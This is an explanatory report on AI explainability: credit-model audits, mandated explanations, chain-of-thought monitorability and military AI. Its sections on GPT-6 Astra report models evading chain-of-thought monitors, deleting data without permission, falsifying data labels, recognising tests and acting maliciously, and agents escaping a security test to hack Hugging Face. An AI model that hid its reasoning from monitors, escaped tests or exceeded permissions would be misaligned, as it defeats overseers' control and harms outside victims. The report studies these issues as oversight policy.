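A regulator could also forbid complex models instead of requiring explanations. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines when this would be wise. In its model, a lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator has slightly different goals, such as a smaller gap between ethnic groups or more caution about a recession. The regulator can't understand a complex model in full, so she can only read a summary of how it uses a few variables and dictate what that summary must show. If she bans complex models, the lender may use only a linear model with a few variables, and she controls the whole model.

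Let $f$ be the lender's ideal model and $f^P$ the regulator's. Let $x_A$ be the variables an audit covers and $x_B$ the variables a simple model may use, each with weights $\beta$. Auditing a complex model is better for the regulator when

$$\min_{\beta} E\left[(f - f^P - x_A'\beta)^2\right] < \min_{\beta} E\left[(f^P - x_B'\beta)^2\right]$$

The left side is the disagreement that remains after she has corrected everything the audit can detect, and the right side is what her own ideal model loses when she reduces it to a simple one.

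Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with past defaults and home-equity credit lines (loans secured on a house). The made-up numbers below are the percentage points such a credit line adds to a borrower's predicted chance of repaying, assuming half the applicants have defaulted before.

| | No past default | Past default |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | +7 | −3 |
| Regulator worried about a recession | +3 | −7 |
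| Regulator who thinks credit lines barely matter | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a ban leaves the lender with past defaults as its only variable, so credit lines count for 0. In the worried regulator's view, the model is then wrong by 3 points for one group and 7 for the other, an average squared error of 29. If she allows the complex model and audits only its use of past defaults, the lender keeps its own figures for credit lines, which she believes are 4 points too high for both groups. The average squared error is then 16, lower than under the ban, even though the audit doesn't cover credit lines, which are what she and the lender disagree about. If she audits the use of credit lines instead, she can subtract the 4 points and remove the error entirely.

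The other regulator should choose the ban, which leaves her with an error of 1. Auditing past defaults leaves an error of 20. Auditing credit lines still leaves an error of 16, because she can correct their average effect but not how it differs between the two groups. Bans suit a regulator whose ideal model is simple and who disagrees with the lender in complicated ways.

There is one kind of disagreement for which neither tool is needed. If the regulator merely cares more than the lender about some applicants, such as those in poor districts, a flexible model that predicts everyone well suits them both. A ban could create a conflict by forcing the lender to sacrifice accuracy for one group to gain it for another. (This assumes plenty of data on every group.)

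Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees using 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. They approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%, and measured how much more often this rule approved white applicants than ethnic minority applicants.

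| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.6 | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.103 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 0.130. The general audit covered the five variables that best predict repayment, while the targeted audit covered the five that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority. Both beat the simple model on accuracy and on the gap between groups. The difference between the audits matters because most explanation programs are designed to summarize a model's overall behavior, which makes them more like the general audit, the weaker of the two.

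The case against simple models is weaker than the table suggests, because the simple model there uses only five variables. A logistic regression with all 518 was nearly as good as the boosted trees. Given a random borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, it ranked them correctly 86.3% of the time, against 86.7% for the trees. So the simple model was less accurate mainly because it left variables out, and hardly at all because it was linear. Nobody could comfortably read 518 weights, but a scorecard with 12 or 30 criteria might recover much of the lost accuracy. An ordinary commercial credit score, used alone, had an error of 0.103, the same as the complex model under the targeted audit.

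The results for a recession are also more mixed than Blattner and colleagues imply. They simulated a downturn in which 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default, and assumed that the lender gives the downturn a weight of 20% and good times 80%. By their figures, the lender's average error would then be 0.131 under the targeted audit, 0.142 under a simple model imposed by the regulator, and 0.123 under a simple model the lender chose for itself. The lender would therefore prefer the audit to a ban on complex models only if the regulator chose the simple model.

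An audit of this kind also finds only the problems the regulator thought to look for. She would have missed the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" unless someone had suggested checking it. The applicant doesn't benefit directly, because only the regulator sees the summary. Audits work well for a known conflict between lender and regulator, but they are a poor replacement for a readable model when nobody yet knows what might be wrong.

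### Can full explanations hurt customers?

Mohammadi and colleagues ask what happens to competition if a law makes every firm explain everything. In their model two firms sell an AI-based product such as a loan. They choose the quality and then the price, and customers differ in how much they care about quality and in which style of explanation suits them. A customer's benefit from a firm is

$$V + \theta q - p - t(1-\xi)d$$

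where $V$ is the basic value of the product, $q$ its quality, $\theta$ the customer's taste for quality and $p$ the price. The last term is what the customer loses when the explanation doesn't fit: $d$ is the distance between the style she would like and the one the firm offers, $t$ is how much this matters to her, and $\xi$ is the level of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). At $\xi = 1$ everything is explained, so the style no longer matters.

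This is good for customers up to a point. Suppose the firms use different styles, customers care a lot about explanations ($t = 100$), and each firm spends 1 on quality. The model's equations then give these results:

| Level of explanation | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' average loss from poor explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 49 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 24 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
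| 98% | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Better explanations make the firms more alike, so customers switch more easily and the price falls. Customers gain from both the explanations and the lower price until the firms can no longer cover the cost of quality. With a full explanation, both firms lose money and leave the market, and customers get nothing. The best legal requirement in this example is therefore just under 98%.

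Mohammadi and colleagues find that a mandatory level of explanation, if the regulator chooses it well, generally does at least as much good overall as leaving firms free to opt out, although the paper's title sounds like an argument against regulation. They do reject requiring full explanation in every market. They also count full explanation as harmful in some cases where both firms use the same style, because the model then has no stable outcome. That seems too strong, since being unable to predict prices with the model doesn't show that customers would suffer from them.

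In the version that Mohammadi and colleagues published in 2025, the regulator considers only customers' interests, and flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. They stress a slightly different mechanism. According to Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, customers may prefer less than full explanations because this encourages firms to compete on product quality.

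The model leaves out most of the usual arguments against explaining. It assumes that explanations cost nothing, that rivals can't use them to copy a firm's AI, that customers can't use them to cheat, and that an explainable product is as accurate as any other. The working paper relies on Rudin for the last assumption, so it fits lending better than language. Dropping these assumptions would make full explanation look even worse, but it would also undermine the paper's more hopeful claim that an unregulated market can do about as well as a regulated one. Firms in the model volunteer a good deal of explanation because it is free and safe. A lender that feared copying would volunteer less, so a legal duty to explain would make more difference.

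The model also favors the firms by assuming that every customer buys from one of the two and that explanations are useful only as a feature buyers enjoy. In lending, the applicant who was refused needs the explanation most, and she bought nothing. She wants it to correct an error, apply again or find out whether the bank discriminated against her, and the model includes none of these benefits. No real lending law demands the full explanation that causes the trouble, and an American refusal letter, which gives up to four reasons, falls far short of 98%.

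## Will AI developers keep their models' reasoning readable?

Lenders can use scorecards instead of opaque models, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has no transparent substitute. In practice, it chooses how much of the model's reasoning to leave in readable text. Developers say they want to keep that text useful for monitoring, but by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported that this was getting harder. The industry's norms against giving up readability to lower costs are also very weak.

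### Why models reason in text at all

Chains of thought began as a way to get better answers. In 2022 researchers at Google found that large language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems if their prompts included examples with the working written out. They noted that the written steps also gave people some view of how a model reached its answer, but their main aim was better performance. Companies had the same aim when they later trained models to write long reasoning without being asked, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024.

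Writing helps because a standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in a row. A model with 100 layers can do up to 100 steps before it picks a token, which is a word or part of a word. It then feeds that token back in at the first layer, which gives it another 100 steps. By writing 1,000 tokens, it can do up to 100,000 steps in sequence, but it can never do more than 100 without writing something that a monitor can read.

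Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues for monitoring on the grounds that if a harmful act needs long planning, the model probably has to do some of that planning in text. Monitoring the text won't catch harm that takes no complex reasoning.

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it as text. Developers can increase it by running some layers several times before each token. If the model above ran 40 of its 100 layers three times, it could do 180 steps before it had to write anything. An extra token requires a pass through all 100 layers, while an extra loop requires a pass through only 40, so the developer saves computation whenever an extra loop can replace an extra token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, mentions studies in which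 looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings in research models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, but it depends less on that text. Other experimental designs feed the model's internal numbers back into it instead of a token, which could leave nothing to read. These designs are attractive because a token carries very little information. Picking one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy. Developers now deal with copying by hiding the chain of thought from customers.

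### What readability costs

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable may have to accept higher costs or a less capable model. This is the monitorability tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well one model, acting as a monitor, could work out what another was doing. In some of the 24 test environments, the monitor had to say whether a hint had influenced an answer. In others it had to spot cheating on a programming task. The score multiplies two rates:

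$$\text{monitorability} = \text{share of true cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power.

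Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each token takes 10 units of computing on the large model and 2 on the small one. The large model solves a problem in 200 tokens, using 2,000 units, and the small model needs 3,000 tokens, using 6,000 units. By choosing the small model, the developer uses three times as much computing and gets fifteen times as much text to monitor. With the same 6,000 units, the large model could have written 600 tokens, which would probably have given better answers. The tax is therefore either the extra 4,000 units or the improvement the large model would have made by using all 6,000. OpenAI uses "tax" in both senses, and calls the loss of capability small.

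These results have limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the pattern. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, which were close to what the models had trained on. OpenAI also ignored waiting time. If a small model has to write fifteen times as much, a customer might mind the wait more than the price.

Developers have also measured the cost of making the text itself clearer. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, so that 200 words of reasoning with 150 in English would earn 0.75. DeepSeek reported that this reward made performance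 slightly worse. In a later test on a smaller model, the mathematics scores held up and the programming scores fell a little. (R1 itself scored 79.8% in the competition, more than R1-Zero, but it also had other training, so the two scores don't isolate the cost of readability.)

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger loss of performance in 2024. They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and asked people to check its solutions in limited time. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model became more accurate, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its work. When training also rewarded solutions that a weaker model could verify, people checked them more reliably, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax".

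DeepSeek wanted its model to reason in one language and lost a little performance, while Kirchner and colleagues wanted arguments that a hurried reader could check and lost half the gain. Neither result shows that the clearer text recorded the model's calculation more faithfully. The loss that may matter most in future is what a leading developer would give up by refusing to use latent reasoning at all, and none of these experiments measured it. In an informal 2025 poll of AI safety researchers, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached human level, but the answers varied enormously.

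Developers may be able to make models easier to monitor with little extra computation. OpenAI found that asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and reading the reasoning behind its reply made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning was short. A developer would need to do this only in the cases it wanted to inspect. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

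### GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces most of a model's reasoning ability, had not noticeably harmed monitorability in two large training runs, but warned that larger runs might. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reported that monitorability was substantially lower than in earlier models.

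Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning. Astra wrote less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the difference between the models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. It remained in a few others. In one of these, which used medical questions, something in the prompt had swayed Astra's answer, but its reasoning gave a separate, plausible justification.

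Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggested that the length of task it could complete this way, measured by how long a person would take, might have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn reasoning off. But the tests show that Astra needs its chain of thought for fewer tasks, and when it doesn't need the text, a monitor has less reason to expect anything useful in it.

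Astra also has more control over how its reasoning is written. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Astra sometimes got past its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do with little reasoning.

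OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged that the model behaved better overall than Sol. In a simulation, it had both models redo the last stage of 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged seriously bad behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. It flagged milder bad behaviour in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra.

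This evidence is weaker than it looks because the flags come from a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, it may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, especially milder faults such as concealing uncertainty. It is less likely to have missed serious misbehaviour such as deleting somebody's data, because that is visible in the action itself, and monitors that saw only actions judged Astra more accurately than they judged Sol.

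Outside tests gave mixed results. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it might be in a test, and Apollo didn't consider the low rate substantial evidence that the model was safe. In simulated security exercises run by the AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

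### Did a new architecture make Astra harder to read?

A few days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of Astra used looped layers. Kahn also reported this, describing the looping as a way to make the model cheaper to run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information's story for causing needless alarm. They said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) notes that Pachocki called the report confused but did not deny it. The replies suggest that Astra contains some looping, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) concludes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

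It is even less clear what the loops did, if Astra has them. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes of architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement covers only control, though The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* applies it to the whole decline. OpenAI also reports that this control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning, an ability that extra loops could plausibly improve. OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, to isolate their effect. Without that comparison, there is no good reason to attribute Astra's higher scores or lower monitorability to the loops.

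Many critics worried more about other companies' future models than about Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Several experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI would normalize the technique and that its rivals would extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

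This fear is reasonable if looping saves nearly as much as the studies suggest. In the two-firm example, each company went opaque because that was more profitable whatever the other did, and a company that can halve its computing costs is in much the same position. Its rivals would have to match its prices, accept lower profits or start looping too. The first company could set off this race unintentionally, even if it limited its own loops carefully, because its rivals would see the lower price but might not know about the limits.

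In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the inquiries, said the work would have been much harder without them. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Much of the benefit of readable reasoning in such a case goes to the victim, so a developer that considers only its own interests will tend to do too little to keep its models' reasoning readable.

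Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that he was deeply worried by the trend and that nothing could yet replace this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of the company's research. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe, but it has not said where the limit is. If OpenAI sets that limit privately, after seeing how good its next model is, rivals can't rely on it when they decide what to build.

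### Later models and other developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, although monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts. If so, the decline had not reversed after one more generation.

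Some of the pressure against readable reasoning comes from customers who want to pay less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens, at token prices 20% lower than before. On one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, the new model used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra, so a customer doing that work would pay about 38% less for output ($1 - 0.78 \times 0.80$). But the tokens saved may include reasoning that a monitor could have used. A developer can lose that reasoning without changing its models' architecture, just by rewarding them for reaching the answer quickly.

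Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. However, Anthropic's tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro once the testers allowed for length.

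The companies use different tests, so these reports can't show whose models are the most readable. The reports do fit Pachocki's prediction that monitoring would get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. An agreement that banned only loops might not preserve much monitorability, because more capable models may need to write less.

### Norms that apply when all else is equal

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published norms for readable reasoning in January 2026, about seven months before Astra. Under these norms, developers should test monitorability and publish the results as appropriate. "All else equal", they should avoid training chains of thought to look nice and, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal numbers, should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of thought.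 They should also treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures.

The norm against making reasoning look nice exists because punishing a model for writing that it intends to cheat may teach it to cheat without writing down its intention. For the same reason, the Forum doesn't recommend publishing chains of thought, since a company that expected the public to read them would be tempted to clean them up. Any training that shapes the text, including DeepSeek's language reward and other attempts to make reasoning clearer, risks making it a worse record of what the model is doing, though rewarding English words is surely much less risky than punishing bad intentions.

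The preference for written reasoning is much weaker because it applies only "all else equal." If latent reasoning is much cheaper, a developer can adopt it without clearly breaking the norm. The Forum says that other considerations may override its recommendations. As an example of a change that a developer might turn down, it gives one that would make the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Companies that cared at all about monitoring would probably turn that down anyway. The norms give little guidance on the harder and perhaps more likely decision of whether to accept a moderate loss of legibility for a large gain in capability.

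### Company agreement, domestic law or treaty

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a coordination problem in which everyone might gain from readable models, but no developer wants to be the only one to accept the "monitorability tax", the disadvantage of keeping a model's reasoning readable. As remedies, it considers a voluntary agreement between companies, domestic policy and an international agreement. Which is needed depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society.

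Suppose a developer with readable models spends $40 of every $100 it earns on computing. If latent reasoning would cut computing costs by 5%, switching would save the developer $2. Losing a few customers or getting some bad publicity could outweigh this, so a voluntary agreement might hold. If latent reasoning would cut costs by half, switching would save $20, and an agreement without penalties would be very fragile. A law with a large enough fine could hold at home, but foreign developers would still save the $20. If they were close competitors, the government would come under pressure to repeal the law unless other countries adopted it too. If latent reasoning would cut costs by 90%, switching would save $36, and even a treaty would be hard to sustain because every country would be tempted to cheat.

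Foreign competition matters as much as the size of the tax. A country whose developers were years ahead could on its own impose quite a large tax, but in a very close race even a small tax could become intolerable. Beyond some point the tax would exceed the benefit to society, and looking for other ways to monitor models would make more sense. Nobody knows how large the tax will be, so nobody can say how near that point is.

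Delaney and colleagues therefore also recommend steps that would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be. They say developers should publish monitorability results, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should work on controlling models that don't reason in text. The research on control would help if efforts to keep reasoning readable failed, but it might also make that failure more likely if developers used early results as an excuse to give up.

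### What would companies have to disclose?

None of the three remedies works if a company can break its promise without anyone noticing. Customers usually see only summaries of the reasoning, and a model with extra loops can still produce a normal-looking chain of thought. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators. They also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed up to October 2026, and gave all three companies the same marks.

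| Indicator | What it would show | Disclosure by each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and basic design | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex problems | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitors | Partial |
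| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman are encouraged that at least one developer has reported on every indicator, which suggests that reporting them all is feasible. But no company has more than partial marks on four of the five, and the companies define and measure them differently. A rival can't tell from such reports whether an agreement is being kept. Choosing the indicators also involved a good deal of judgement. The original authors scored 21 candidates themselves and then consulted about ten other researchers.

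The first indicator would do the most to reveal latent reasoning. Greenblatt and two colleagues have similarly proposed that developers report the longest calculation a model can do without a readable intermediate step, and that outsiders verify it. In the example of the 100-layer model, looping would raise this figure from 100 to 180. The figure is a far more precise basis for agreement than "readable reasoning", although it would not rise if a model got more done within the same 100 steps.

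Outside inspectors could check this without revealing a company's design to its rivals. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, in a trial risk assessment. Anthropic says it would generally seek to give outside evaluators architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such details could easily leak.

Disclosure gives each company some assurance about what the others are doing. That can be enough if they would all prefer to keep their models' reasoning readable as long as their rivals do, but it won't stop a company that gains by going opaque regardless of what the others do. Davies and Bearman had hoped that publishing bad results would also embarrass companies into changing what they do. They concede that OpenAI published bad results for Astra, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

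### Would an agreement be legal?

Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's launch that it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared limits for monitorability to avoid races to the bottom. Competition law may hinder such an agreement. America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading developers not to use a cheaper technology could keep prices up. The companies would risk lawsuits from customers as well as the government, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

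Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court answered that the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Developers who agreed to keep their models' reasoning readable because cheaper models would be dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that their agreement is closer to an ordinary safety standard, because it covers one technical feature and leaves them free to compete on price and quality.

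Two cases against car makers show why authorities distrust agreements between competitors about technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements held back technology that protected the public, while an agreement to keep reasoning readable would hold back technology that might endanger it. A court could consider this difference, but a company's lawyers can't be sure it would. American regulators also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which made the legal risk harder to judge.

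Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of September 29, 2026 with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and provides for meetings between the companies, but it cannot change the Sherman Act. Although a meeting the government approves of is less likely to lead to a federal prosecution, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue over what the companies agreed there. The companies would face much less legal risk if they shared only test methods and safety findings, and avoided prices, release dates and joint promises about what to build.

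Developers can also ask for a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. If Congress required readable reasoning, developers would not need an agreement with their rivals. This is legally the simplest route for companies that want shared limits, although the law would bind only developers that sell in the United States.

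## Why do armed forces use systems they cannot explain?

Armed forces use AI they cannot explain because they want to act faster than their enemies, fear falling behind, have secrets to keep, and depend on commercial models that nobody fully understands. They also have strong reasons to want systems they can understand, and American policy used to give those reasons more weight than it does now. The laws that push lenders to explain their decisions mostly do not apply to armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

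### Speed, fear, secrecy and commercial models

A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, which leaves its crew no time to study an explanation. But the need to respond quickly doesn't by itself require an opaque model. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in use since 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, using rules that engineers can read, based on measurements such as speed and heading. Quick response becomes a reason to use an opaque model when the system must also recognise things in images. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must tell a tank from a tractor on its own, and neural networks do this far better than any readable model.

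Fear of falling behind affects decisions made years before a battle. When the prize is winning a war, even an uncertain performance advantage can seem worth having. Beliefs about the enemy add to this fear. In June 2026, President Trump wrote to his security agencies that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He cited no evidence, and the competitors may well believe the same of America. Neither side can easily correct the other's belief, because both keep their systems secret.

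Armed forces have a good reason to hide a model from the enemy, who could cover up the features it uses to spot a missile launcher, or paint them on decoys. This is not a reason to hide how it works from their own commanders, because a readable model can stay classified. Classification also prevents allies and independent researchers who might have found the model's faults from examining it.

Armed forces also buy language models that companies build for the general market. These models can summarise intelligence and draft plans, and no interpretable model can replace them. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of such models on its most secret networks, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. An army can insist that its engineers understand the software they write, but when it buys a language model, it gets one that the developer can't fully explain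 and that may behave differently after each update.

### What commanders gain from understanding a system

International law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A commander remains responsible for these judgements when software suggests the target. If her screen shows only "missile launcher, 91%", she can't tell whether the system recognised the launcher's outline or the kind of clearing where launchers often park. Seeing the image, its date and the features the system relied on would help her check the identification. She doesn't need to follow the whole calculation, just as she doesn't need to know how a radar filters out noise.

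Understanding a system also helps an army find faults in it before an enemy does. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a test in which eight Marines tried to approach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. All eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot had learned to recognise people walking, and engineers who could see what it had learned might have predicted the failure.

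A misunderstood warning could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov knew what kind of evidence the computer was using and could compare it with another source, even though he didn't trace the computer's calculation. A system that merged all the sensors into one opaque warning would have made that comparison harder.

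### From "traceable" to "speed wins"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including traceability. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) repeats the definition, which is that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", including through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This is a weaker requirement than it seems, because engineers who kept good records of how they trained a neural network might meet it without being able to explain why the network mistook a truck for a launcher.

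*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designers of autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", as appropriate to the consequences of a failure. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before deployment. A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

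The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that suggests a target for an officer to approve is probably exempt, even if she approves nearly everything it suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software which selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on January 9 that prioritizes speed. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He tells his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment presumably means how well a system does what its users intend. He wants the newest commercial models in use "within 30 days of public release". He sets up a monthly "Barrier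 Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", and his list of "blockers" includes policies on testing and certification.

Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive the requirement that weapons be explainable. Hegseth doesn't tell it to, but he also never uses the words "explainable" or "traceable" in the public text. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* reports a speech in which he listed testing among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks. That could mean faster tests or fewer tests.

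Trump's June memorandum requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. An operator can do this with an opaque system if its mistakes become visible in time. Trump also ordered standard testing methods and an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision that compressed testing. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*. The memorandum doesn't mention explainability, so the 2023 requirement may not survive the revision. Congress could write its own rules, and a Senate committee has approved some, but it is uncertain whether they will become law,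 as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes.

The older principles still have some effect. Since September 8, Pentagon teams that write software with AI have had to record which models, versions and major datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But when the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, four of the ten said their project's requirements were not in line with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts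 by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

### Operation Epic Fury

On February 28, seven weeks after Hegseth issued the strategy, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign against Iran. Its planners used Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staff select targets. Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*, which relays a Washington Post report, states that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude, and that the two systems together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

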